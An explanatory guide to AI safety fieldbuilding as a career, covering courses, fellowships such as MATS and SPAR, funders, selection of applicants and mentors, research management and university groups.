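# AI safety fieldbuilding as a career: what the work involves and who it suits

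## What fieldbuilding means in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for technical research and policy work that aims to lower the risk of a catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a philosophy paper, discusses the mismatch between the two meanings. Fieldbuilders mostly use the narrow meaning, as does *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

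Fieldbuilding is the work of finding, training, connecting and supporting the people who work on AI safety, and of building the organisations and services they rely on. Some funders call it capacity building. Ryan Kidd, for example, has since late 2022 co-led MATS, a programme in which new researchers do a project under an experienced mentor. He had been through the programme, and got the job after sending its co-organiser a document on how he would improve it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes his story and several others from people in the field. Asya Bergal makes grants for this kind of work and chose people whose careers support her case for it, so the stories are weaker evidence of whether fieldbuilding succeeds than of what the jobs involve.

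Direct work is work on the problem itself. Neel Nanda, another of Bergal's cases, is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind who specialises in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. A generalist holds a non-research job that spans several functions. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety and decided research did not interest her. She worked as a web developer, ran the Manifest conference in 2024 and then founded The Curve, an event that brings together people who disagree about AI.

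The talent funnel is the series of stages from first hearing of AI safety to holding a full-time job in it, with people dropping out at each stage. Adam Kaufman, now a member of technical staff at the research organisation Redwood Research, got there through steps that fieldbuilders had arranged. At Harvard he joined a reading group that the student AI safety team ran. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, and he then did MATS there before taking the job.

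### The kinds of work

There is no standard fieldbuilding job. The table gives six common kinds of work, each with an example and a typical task.

| Kind of work | Example | What people do day to day |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | BlueDot Impact | Write a curriculum, then teach it in online seminars |
| Mentored fellowships | MATS | Match newcomers with mentors and help them keep their projects on course |
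| Career advice | 80,000 Hours | Hold one-to-one calls; a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer may all fall on the same day |
| Student and local groups | Harvard's AI Safety Student Team | Run reading groups and retreats, and nudge promising members to apply for programmes |
| Events | The Curve | Decide whom to invite, and deal with venues and vendors |
| New organisations | Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour | Settle on an agenda, find the first colleagues, raise starting money |

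Apollo itself does direct work. Founding it was fieldbuilding all the same, because it gave other researchers somewhere to work.

Some fieldbuilders run shared offices. Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, California, hosts organisations and individuals who work on AI safety, and LISA does something similar in London. Constellation's staff decide who gets a desk, whether for a few days or for months. They also run programmes in the same building: the Astra Fellowship, which pairs newer researchers with senior advisers, a visiting fellowship of three to six months for people already in the field, and an incubator that gives young organisations space and operational help. The hope is that people who work near each other will hear about jobs and start projects together. Constellation's website supports this only with praise from people who have worked there, which is weak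 evidence. However, Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that the chance to visit had mattered to his career.

Public communication counts as fieldbuilding because a video or an essay is often someone's first contact with AI safety. 80,000 Hours includes its own podcast and its video series *AI in Context*, along with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Aric Floyd, who hosts the videos, had acted in film and television and done short stretches of community-building work before 80,000 Hours hired him. Bergal says a few books and videos have been enormously influential, but most people who make them should expect a small audience. She thinks a workshop, by contrast, can change people's careers without being exceptionally good.

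Grantmakers decide which of these projects get money. Hazell (2026) wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* after two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and shortly before he joined another funder. He says that, as outsiders imagine, grantmakers investigate proposals and write recommendations for senior colleagues. They can also reshape a proposal, for instance by asking for a different budget or tying the second half of the money to milestones. Sometimes they start without a proposal, decide that something is missing from the field, and look for a founder to build it. Hazell guesses that he spent another third of his time advising grantees, writing memos, helping with hiring and introducing people to each other. The drawbacks he describes are that grantmakers seldom get to explore one question in depth, have little to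 show in public for good work, and have to turn people down, sometimes only because nobody has time to assess the idea properly.

Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, though he spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. The staff numbers in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of eleven funders, add up to about 110, but that total probably includes staff who aren't grantmakers. Either way, each grantmaker handles a lot of money. Coefficient Giving (2026), advertising for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists, told applicants that each grantmaker is responsible for over $10 million a year on average.

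### Jobs that are hard to place

Some jobs are harder to classify than those described so far, and the available definitions do not always help. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use, covers anything aimed at growing, shaping or improving AI safety as an intellectual community. That definition is broad enough to include a good research paper. It is more useful to classify a job by its main product. A job is fieldbuilding if it mainly produces people, contacts or organisations that the rest of the field can draw on, and direct work if it mainly produces findings or policy.

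By that test, a professor who trains students has a direct-work job that includes some fieldbuilding, namely the hours spent supervising. 80,000 Hours notes that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of people, but that one who cares little about mentoring will not develop much talent.

A research manager helps researchers plan and finish their projects. 80,000 Hours lists this role as fieldbuilding without qualification. It is clearly fieldbuilding at MATS, whose fellows go on to work all over the field. But the head of a research team at an AI company, who is responsible for the team's findings, is doing direct work, even if the two jobs involve similar daily tasks.

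To be useful, the term "fieldbuilder" has to exclude an accountant who keeps one safety institute running. She supports people who work on AI safety, so the definition read literally includes her, but it would then also include everyone on the payroll of every safety organisation. If she set up bookkeeping for a dozen new organisations, she would be building a service that the field relies on, and it would be fair to call her a fieldbuilder.

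Employers in the field also distinguish between "hard" and "soft" operations. Hard operations are finance, law and human resources, where professional expertise matters most. An organisation can usually hire an experienced accountant who knows nothing about AI risk. Soft operations include programme management and talent management, where formal expertise matters less than knowing the field, such as who is working on what, which mentor would suit which applicant, and which unusual projects deserve a chance. Organisations tend to look for these people inside the AI safety community, and say they struggle to find them. Fieldbuilding includes much of soft operations but very little of hard operations. Outsiders do get hired, though. For example, Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck, a programme operations associate whose biography appears in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, came to the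 funder with a background in management consulting.

Fellowships at AI companies are the hardest to classify, because a single programme may prepare people both for safety work and for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week in the United States. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) lists its tracks. Fellows on the safety track study topics such as how people can supervise very capable systems. The tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems are for strong engineers who want to train, evaluate and debug large language models at scale. The safety track is fieldbuilding on any definition. The engineering tracks teach skills that companies can use for either kind of work, so we would need to know where the fellows went to work afterwards before calling those tracks fieldbuilding.

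OpenAI's Safety Fellowship raises a milder difficulty, since some of its fellows may be doing AI safety only in the broad sense. Its priorities include ethics and privacy as well as severe misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reported that the fellowship pays outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers them desks at Constellation, but gives them no access to the company's internal systems. Both companies' fellowships also let them assess possible recruits at length, an interest that an independent fellowship does not have.

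### How it became paid work

Before 2021, students did a good deal of fieldbuilding in their spare time. Many of them came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. Kidd helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD. Bergal thinks that until 2023, far more of the people now doing important safety work had entered the field through effective altruism than by encountering AI safety directly, but that the direct route has since become more common.

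*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper by outside observers Ahmed and colleagues, traces how ideas from effective altruism spread into the new field through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, argues in a summary of the research that the community fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that anyone weighing its claims about AI should understand how. On this view, career advisers and forum moderators pass on a way of thinking as well as information about jobs.

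MATS began as a spare-time project and is now an employer. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Hazell quotes the funder's chief executive as saying that MATS admits 4 to 7% of applicants.

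Much of the rest dates from the same few years. Constellation opened in 2021, BlueDot Impact began its courses at about that time, and Harvard's student team and the Center for AI Safety followed in 2022. Kidd took the first round of a course called AI Safety Fundamentals before he joined the MATS pilot. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page lists workshops, competitions, fellowships and online resources, which would once have taken several volunteer groups to provide. Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a remote mentoring programme called SPAR, grew from three staff in January 2026 to twelve within the year. There are also programmes to train fieldbuilders. Constellation hosted a three-month residency for generalists in the summer of 2026. By November, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed two new programmes that had come out of it,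 one for senior security professionals and one for technical people moving into policy.

Muehlhauser (2017), writing for Open Philanthropy, looked at how philanthropists had tried to grow young fields, choosing cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016. He concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, student clubs) and that these often work.

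Muehlhauser's fullest case study is bioethics. Funders put perhaps $10 million to $20 million into the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Much of it went to two institutes, one of which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. But Muehlhauser says the funders got lucky, because doctors had largely left the subject alone just as new treatments and scandals made it urgent. He could not establish how fast the field would have grown without the money.

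Efforts to build the fields of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology went badly. Advocates of both courted the public before they had much science to show, and spoke dismissively of the established scientists whose help they needed. Muehlhauser suspects this stunted both fields, but allows that their central claims may have been too doubtful to attract anyone. He studied all his cases quickly except bioethics.

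### How big the field is, and who pays for it

80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The later figure comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from a total of 400 in his count for 2022.

For each organisation, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Part of the apparent growth comes from his second count including more organisations. He also left out researchers who work on safety only part of the time, and he acknowledges that he may have undercounted the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His total can't be used to work out the number of fieldbuilders, because he classified MATS and Constellation as technical research.

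No recount of the whole field seems to have appeared for 2026, but Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported a partial one in March 2026. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the number was too low but declined to give their own. Glass.ai found 119 such people at Anthropic, where McAleese had put the number at 40 a year earlier. Hiring explains some of that difference, but Glass.ai also used a broader definition that included temporary fellows and people who work on chatbots' effects on mental health.

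The 2025 headcount already seems out of date. Kairos and Constellation expect AI safety fellowships to train around 2,300 people in 2026, roughly twice McAleese's count of the whole field, although many of them will not stay in it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety papers at the machine learning and AI ethics conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Many of their authors are presumably academics who have never done a fellowship.

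Funding has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The funder has also started Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious safety organisations. Bergal's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. When she wrote in early 2026, the team had 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmakers.

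According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are rough and count some money twice, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of what the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026 as Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation give more. For now, a large part of fieldbuilding depends on its money. Bergal's team has funded MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation, The Curve and many university groups. It has also funded 80,000 Hours, the best-known career guide that recommends fieldbuilding, which means the guide takes money from the funder that most wants people to go into fieldbuilding.

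## Running courses, fellowships and mentoring

An organiser setting up a training programme has to decide who it is for, what to teach, how to select participants, who will supervise them and how they will find their next position. BlueDot Impact, SPAR and MATS differ on nearly all of these. BlueDot teaches thousands of people in online discussion groups, SPAR gives hundreds a part-time research project, and MATS brings about a hundred at a time into an office to do research full-time.

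### Three designs

Most people who come to BlueDot Impact start with *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The course runs over five days or five weeks. Each five-hour unit has three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour video call in which about eight participants discuss the material with a facilitator. BlueDot also runs courses on governance, technical safety and biosecurity, and a two-hour introduction that people work through alone. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024, and its *About us* page now puts the total above 10,000. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year.

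SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, lets people try research without leaving a job or a degree. Mentees work remotely on one project for three months and can commit 5 to 20 hours a week. In autumn 2025 SPAR offered more than 80 projects and expected over 200 mentees, and by spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects. Kairos, which runs the programme, expects to accept well over 500 people in the latest round.

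MATS requires much more time and pays its fellows. Its autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, and MATS normally expects 40 hours of work a week. The summer 2027 fellowship lasts nearly twelve weeks and offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing power for experiments, and housing, food and travel. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

| | BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* | SPAR | MATS |
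|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 days or 5 weeks | 3 months | 10 to 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months |
| Hours a week | 25 or 5 | 5 to 20 | 40 |
| Place | Online | Online | Berkeley and London |
| Size | Groups of about 8 | Over 500 in the latest round | About 100 a cohort |
| Guidance | Facilitator | Mentor | Mentor and research manager |
| What participants get | Teaching and a certificate | A project and a demo day that employers attend | Stipend, compute, housing, food and travel |

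None of the three seems to publish a full cost per participant. MATS spends $43,200 on the stipend and compute for each summer fellow, before housing and staff. BlueDot has raised $71 million, or about $7,000 for each person trained, but a course place must cost much less than that, because the money also covers $12.6 million in grants and presumably some future growth. Kairos says that adding another mentee to SPAR costs little, but gives no figure. It now thinks SPAR should economise less on things like compute and hire more staff, so the programme will probably get more expensive.

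### Whom to train, and in what

The most promising applicants to a programme are often not the ones it would help most. A strong PhD student might find a safety job within a year anyway, and six months sooner with a fellowship, while a career-changer with a weaker record might never find one without help. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS deliberately takes people like the student because he sees mentors as the field's main bottleneck. A fellow who soon leads research can supervise others, and many MATS fellows have gone on to mentor at SPAR or at AI Safety Camp, another part-time research programme.

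A programme can wrongly take credit for people who would have succeeded without it. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme, and choosing the strongest applicants makes that difference harder to see. Kidd concedes that MATS still finds its counterfactual impact hard to judge, even after years of studying its results.

BlueDot accepts a much wider range of people. It tells applicants that it does not care about their CVs, and recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. This makes sense for a 25-hour course that costs little per person, but the same approach would be expensive for a MATS cohort.

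Newcomers need a syllabus, but organisers can use a good one that someone else has written. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum, with 10 to 12 people meeting in person on five Monday evenings. The same group's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* uses exercises from ARENA, a technical training programme, on fourteen Saturdays. Borrowing material saves a local organiser months of writing, and they can spend that time on the discussions. However, the syllabus will suit some participants badly, and material about AI dates fast, so somebody has to keep revising it.

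BlueDot runs a sequence of courses to accommodate participants' different backgrounds. It recommends taking its AGI Strategy course before the governance course, expects people on the technical course to know roughly how language models are trained, and asks for coding experience before its 30-hour project course.

Fellowships mostly teach through a project. Fellows learn what their own research requires, which is efficient, but they can do good work without having thought much about why it matters for safety. MATS has tried several times to address this with workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but Kidd says few fellows engaged with them compared with the programme's seminars.

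### Recruiting and selecting

SPAR received 2,400 applications in one round and 6,000 in the next, six months later. Kairos says many applicants gave recent events in AI as the reason for their interest. Strong applications also increased, but more slowly than the total. If SPAR accepts a little over 500 people, its acceptance rate is between 8% and 9%.

The argument for advertising widely is that good candidates are often outside the networks that organisers know. But it burdens staff, who have to read every application, and the people who are turned away. Haimes, who lives in Colorado and doesn't want to move, told Kidd that advertising widely persuades many people to work on AI risk and then leaves most of them without support. Kidd answered that MATS takes some remote participants, that remote programmes such as SPAR and BlueDot exist for the others, and that some people can spend three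 months in a hub and take what they learned home. He also said that anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job should move to the San Francisco Bay Area, which lends some support to Haimes's point.

Applying also takes a lot of time. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety, spent largely on reading mentors' pages about one project after another.

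MATS's selection process for its winter 2027 cohort took more than two months. The first stage closed on 6 September and took applicants a few hours. They wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, answered some shorter questions and sat a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants for empirical research who passed then took standardised assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who passed that stage applied to particular streams, each run by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors read the applications in October and often added interviews or work tests. Neel Nanda's work test for mechanistic interpretability takes about ten hours. Offers went out in November for a January start.

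MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application, according to Kidd's comments under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). These two ways of calculating the rate probably explain the range of 4 to 7% that Coefficient Giving's chief executive has quoted.

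A low acceptance rate is a poor measure of how good the accepted people are. As SPAR's recent growth shows, thousands of extra weak applications would lower the rate even if the strongest applicants stayed the same.

AI increases the number of applications and makes them harder to assess. Assessors used to be able to tell from a written answer whether the applicant understood the question and cared enough to spend an evening on it. Now a chatbot can write a competent answer in seconds, so a weak applicant's essay starts to look like a strong applicant's, and sending ten applications takes little more effort than sending one. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of AI-written applications to these programmes, and Kairos does not attribute the weaker applications it receives to AI writing. MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the form unless a particular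 test allows it, and says it monitors for violations and may disqualify people. But the ban is hard to enforce against applicants who hide their AI use carefully.

So programmes rely more on evidence other than prose. MATS uses timed reasoning tests, coding tests, references and interviews. AI Safety Montréal asks applicants for a sample of code they have written. Some of these have the same weakness as essays, since AI can also write code and an applicant at home can get help with a test. A live interview is harder to fake, but it takes up mentors' time, which is a fellowship's scarcest resource. MATS therefore has a sensible order, giving everyone the tests that take little time to run and saving the more time-consuming ones for the few applicants who remain. A test that allowed AI and measured how well applicants used it would remove the need to police its use, and would be closer to how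 people now do research.

Kairos has had to automate much of its screening to cope with the number of applications. An automated screen can quickly reject clearly unsuitable applicants, but whoever sets it up should read a sample of the rejected applications to check whether it is also rejecting strong candidates.

### Finding mentors and matching them

For the second MATS cohort, Kidd chose mentors whose writing had influenced him or who happened to work in the same office. He came to think this was an arbitrary way to steer a young field, particularly once MATS had money for 60 fellows. He then set up a committee of experts, the sort of people Coefficient Giving would consult about its own grants.

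In one summer cohort, 275 people applied to be MATS mentors, and about 30 advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. Staff decided on the rest, using ratings from past fellows where they had them and making sure that some less popular research agendas were included. Overall, MATS rejected about 80% of the applicants.

Kidd calls this a chain of trust. MATS trusts the committee to judge mentors, and mentors to choose fellows, because they know more about those tasks than the staff do. Haimes was suspicious of a committee modelled on the main funder's advisers. Kidd replied that the funder had discussed research priorities with MATS a good deal early on, but that MATS had chosen mentors without consulting it for at least two and a half years. That answers the worry about direct interference, but the two organisations could still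 make similar choices because they listen to similar people.

Another commenter on Kidd's essay complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment, in favour of people working on easier and less useful ones. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned only two mentors and that the committee had included experts in their field. The commenter accepted the first point and praised MATS as unusually well run, but did not think deferring to a committee excused the result. This is a fair objection to any programme that delegates this much, because nobody has to defend the overall mix of research if each decision-maker defers to the next.

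SPAR sets a lower bar for mentors, which lets it offer many more projects. It typically looks for research experience like that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. Newer mentors get practice in supervising, but their mentees are more likely to be supervised poorly. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support them. It could also recruit some stronger mentors from the applicants MATS turns down. Kidd says that each year at least a hundred are good enough but don't get a place, and he passes their names to other programmes.

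BlueDot needs many facilitators. A thousand participants in groups of eight make about 125 groups, too many for a handful of senior researchers to lead. The main skill is running a discussion, although BlueDot says all its facilitators are experts in AI safety.

Matching can be as simple as finding people who are free at the same time, which is largely what BlueDot does. At SPAR, mentors review applications as they come in, and popular projects fill quickly. This places people fast, but a strong candidate who applies near the deadline may find the best project gone. MATS waits until mentors and applicants have ranked each other, then uses both rankings to decide on offers. In its Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. That is a large share of a ten- or twelve-week program, but a bad match could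 waste the whole program.

### Are MATS fellows getting better?

Kidd wrote in a comment on the same essay that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years. This astonished Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. He thought the quality of the median participant had obviously been falling for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of the programme, half the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

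Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, scores on a standard coding test and the jobs fellows went on to get had all improved. He thought Habryka's claim about half the fellows was wrong. He agreed that the average fellow now spends more time on machine-learning experiments and less on reading about strategy, but thought this was good because the field had moved from theory towards experiments.

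Habryka did not find the numbers persuasive. He argued that as a programme becomes more prestigious, more people apply for the prestige and learn to look like what the selectors want, so he would expect the acceptance rate to fall. He added that mentors' ratings could rise because MATS now has more mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill, and that good placements could mean companies are hiring for that skill. Kidd replied that he had not offered the acceptance rate as proof on its own.

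Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts gave a more mixed account in the same discussion. Some people in the later cohort did seem never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. The earlier cohort had more people who were clearly out of their depth, but also more who were outstanding. If that is typical, the average participant could have become stronger while the number of exceptional ones fell, and Kidd and Habryka could both be partly right.

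Kidd's evidence shows that MATS has become better at finding people with technical skill, but not that they understand AI risk, which none of his measures tests. Habryka's evidence is his own impression of the people he has met. Two fairly easy checks would help. MATS could look at ratings from mentors who have taught in many cohorts, which would remove the effect of changing mentors, and it could ask fellows to explain the main arguments about AI risk without notes or a chatbot.

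Whether a programme should select for that understanding is a separate question. An engineer can build useful tools for safety research without worrying about extinction, and many senior researchers have more ideas than people to carry them out. But fellows choose their own jobs afterwards, and someone who never cared about the problem has less reason to turn down a better-paid job in capabilities work.

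### Running the weeks, and the research manager's job

Kidd thinks people get more out of a programme when they can meet in person. At an online careers fair for SPAR, he says, he could meet at most the 300 people attending, but 300 people who came to Berkeley might meet a thousand others. They would also hear opinions that researchers don't publish. His argument is plausible, but in-person programmes exclude people who can't get a visa or leave their families, and MATS allows remote participation only case by case.

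Part-time programmes reach those people, but participants can easily neglect the course when they have work or an exam. AI Safety Montréal takes a refundable $300 deposit for its Saturday programme, presumably to keep people coming.

Full-time fellows can get stuck too, because they see little of their mentors. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, but a former member of its London staff writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the default is half an hour, and that a research manager helps with everything else, from career plans to sleep.

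Cameron Holmes did the job in London in 2025 after ten years as a product manager in financial technology. In *About my Job*, Holmes describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour every week to go over recent results, look for weaknesses in the next experiment, set goals and prepare questions for the mentor. Follow-up took roughly another hour per fellow, though this varied a lot from week to week. It might mean commenting on a draft paper, writing up notes for the mentor, helping with a job application or chasing a reimbursement.

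Daniel Filan, a former senior research manager at MATS, assumed about six fellows per manager when he described the job. By Holmes's estimates, six fellows would take around nine hours a week. Much of the rest of the week goes on running the programme. Holmes planned talks and socials, set up a catering system, looked for new offices and, after promotion, managed other research managers. London's managers also met weekly to discuss difficult cases without using names. By the end, Holmes was spending less than half the week on direct research management, and found the internal projects less rewarding but possibly more useful.

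Other programmes give managers a heavier load. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* is a first-hand account of managing six research groups on a part-time fellowship called MARS, and describes a typical contract as five groups, each with a mentor and three or four mentees. A manager cannot give 15 or 20 people the attention that Holmes describes, and so has to work mainly with the groups. The piece lists the drawbacks as having no time for one's own research and finding other people's problems tiring.

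Fellows need different things from the same manager. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked in fusion research before joining MATS, says some want to go into technical detail, some need a schedule, and others mostly need to talk about how hard they are finding the fellowship. His former colleague Avery Griffin says a manager has to be able to notice what a fellow isn't saying within half an hour.

The mentor, not the research manager, supervises the science. Holmes occasionally advised on research direction but found that deep technical knowledge often wasn't necessary, because simple questions about priorities or uncertainties could be enough. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also says that a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. But Filan and his colleagues say that friendliness isn't enough, and that managers need some research experience to give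 useful feedback. MATS's job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), asks for two to five years' experience, which can be in managing projects or people rather than in research.

Habryka thinks MATS as a whole is weaker because hardly anyone on its staff is a great researcher, or even tries to do the kind of work the programme teaches, which makes it harder for them to steer the programme. His criticism matters more for decisions about which mentors and research agendas to back than for the weekly meeting with a fellow, where the mentor is there to catch scientific mistakes.

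A manager can fail by being too polite or by imposing too much structure. Holmes had to make a conscious effort to push back, having seen that support without criticism early on could send a fellow into weeks of uninformative experiments. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager whose team was unhappy that he made them write down their aims each morning and their results each evening, and prepare slides for their weekly one-to-one meetings. Holmes also offers daily check-ins, but as one of many services, for fellows who want them.

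Fellows at MATS estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done on average. Filan points out that for a manager with six fellows, this adds up to about one extra fellow's work. He calls it plausible but not obvious that the figure can be taken at face value. Caution is right, because people are bad at guessing what they would have done without help, and they may overrate the help of someone they like. Even half the effect would be a respectable result for nine hours a week of meetings and follow-up, though a less impressive one for a full salary.

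80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck, since the people who know enough about safety research usually want to do it themselves. The claim comes from a conversation with Kidd, who employs research managers and needs more of them. Kairos also plans to hire research managers for SPAR, which suggests that Kidd's organization isn't the only one that needs them.

### Getting people into their next position

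A programme can keep supporting its best participants or send them straight to employers. MATS often keeps supporting them. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentoring, and MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts. MATS's *Program Manager*, another job advertisement, puts the size of an extension cohort at about 80 people. Extensions give fellows time to finish research that takes longer than ten weeks, and give mentors longer to decide whether to hire them. But people can also drift from one temporary post to another, and a fellow who is ready for a job should probably take it.

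SPAR ends with a demo day, where mentees show their work to organisations that may be hiring. BlueDot Impact offers in-person programmes and grants for changing career, and says that within six months 25% of its graduates find roles it considers impactful.

Employers and other programmes often don't hear about promising participants. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database where fieldbuilding organisations can record information about applicants and participants who agree to it. This could save good candidates from having to prove themselves from scratch with every application. But one poor assessment could also hurt someone's chances across the field, so it matters that candidates can see everything written about them. Kairos promises that they will be able to, and that they can add to their profiles or opt out.

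Career advisers help people choose what to do next. Research managers do some of this work too. Holmes discussed options with fellows, read their applications and gave them mock interviews. A dedicated adviser, like those who take 80,000 Hours' one-to-one calls, sees many more people but knows each of them less well. Advisers also seem to refer clients to people who do the jobs they ask about, since Holmes heard in most weeks from 80,000 Hours clients who wanted to know what a research manager does. No adviser seems to have published an hour-by-hour account like Holmes's.

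An organisation can offer many people one conversation each or a few people continuing help. A single call takes little time and may be enough for someone choosing between two offers, but it does little for someone who faces a year of rejections. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS* recommends Successif, a career-change service that it says offers regular calls until the client has made the move. The recommendation is not based on personal experience of the service.

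Advisers also have to decide whether to start with current vacancies. Doing so is the quickest way to get someone hired, but it leads many people to apply for the same few research jobs. BlueDot Impact advises people to choose a problem they want to solve before looking at jobs. This may lead them to work that nobody is doing yet, but it suits people with savings or a grant better than people who need a salary next month, so advisers ought to ask about each person's finances.

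## Running groups, workshops and conferences

Many applicants to SPAR or MATS first hear about AI safety through a student group. In a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey, people in the field named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Students run the groups alongside their degrees. Professional fieldbuilders advise them and run many of the workshops and conferences that keen members go to next.

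### A year in a university group

Harvard's group started in spring 2022 to encourage undergraduates to pursue careers in technical safety. It had more than 15 active members after three months, according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, and grew quickly that autumn alongside a sister group at MIT. In their account of the semester, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organisers are unusually frank about what went badly.

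The year begins with recruitment, because students choose their clubs in the first weeks of term. The Harvard and MIT organisers advertised to advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked well-connected members to message their friends. They presented alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, more as an interesting technical puzzle than as a moral duty. Over 230 people applied for the introductory reading groups and about 130 enrolled. Lucy and Josh describe recruiting at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Department newsletters worked far better for them than anything else, while stalls at club fairs took a lot of time and often missed the most promising students.

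Each reading group at Harvard and MIT met for two hours a week to eat, read the week's material and then discuss it. *AI Safety University Organizing*, which summarises a meeting of organisers from many groups, lists reading during the session as a lesson held with high confidence. Georgia Tech's group may return to reading in sessions because many of its members stopped doing the reading at home.

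Many participants drop out. About 60 of the 130 participants were still attending when the Harvard and MIT organisers wrote their account. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026) says that technical groups there ended at about half their starting size and policy groups at 85%. It suggests starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people to finish with five or six.

Organisers disagree about what to teach. Many Harvard and MIT students liked the interpretability material best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left, so the organisers planned to teach technical topics earlier. Georgia Tech's organisers are instead shifting towards strategy and the reasons for caring about AI safety. Both approaches could suit their own members, since the Harvard and MIT groups had recruited people by promising technical puzzles.

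Members who finish the introduction need something harder to do. The Harvard and MIT groups paired 20 students with research mentors but started in late October, so most of the students did little research that term. At UBC, 15 people spent seven Thursday evenings on ARENA's programming exercises and got halfway through the opening chapter. At Georgia Tech, about 40 people worked through similar material and asked for help when they wanted it. Only two of them still work with the group, which now prefers workshops of two or three hours on a single topic.

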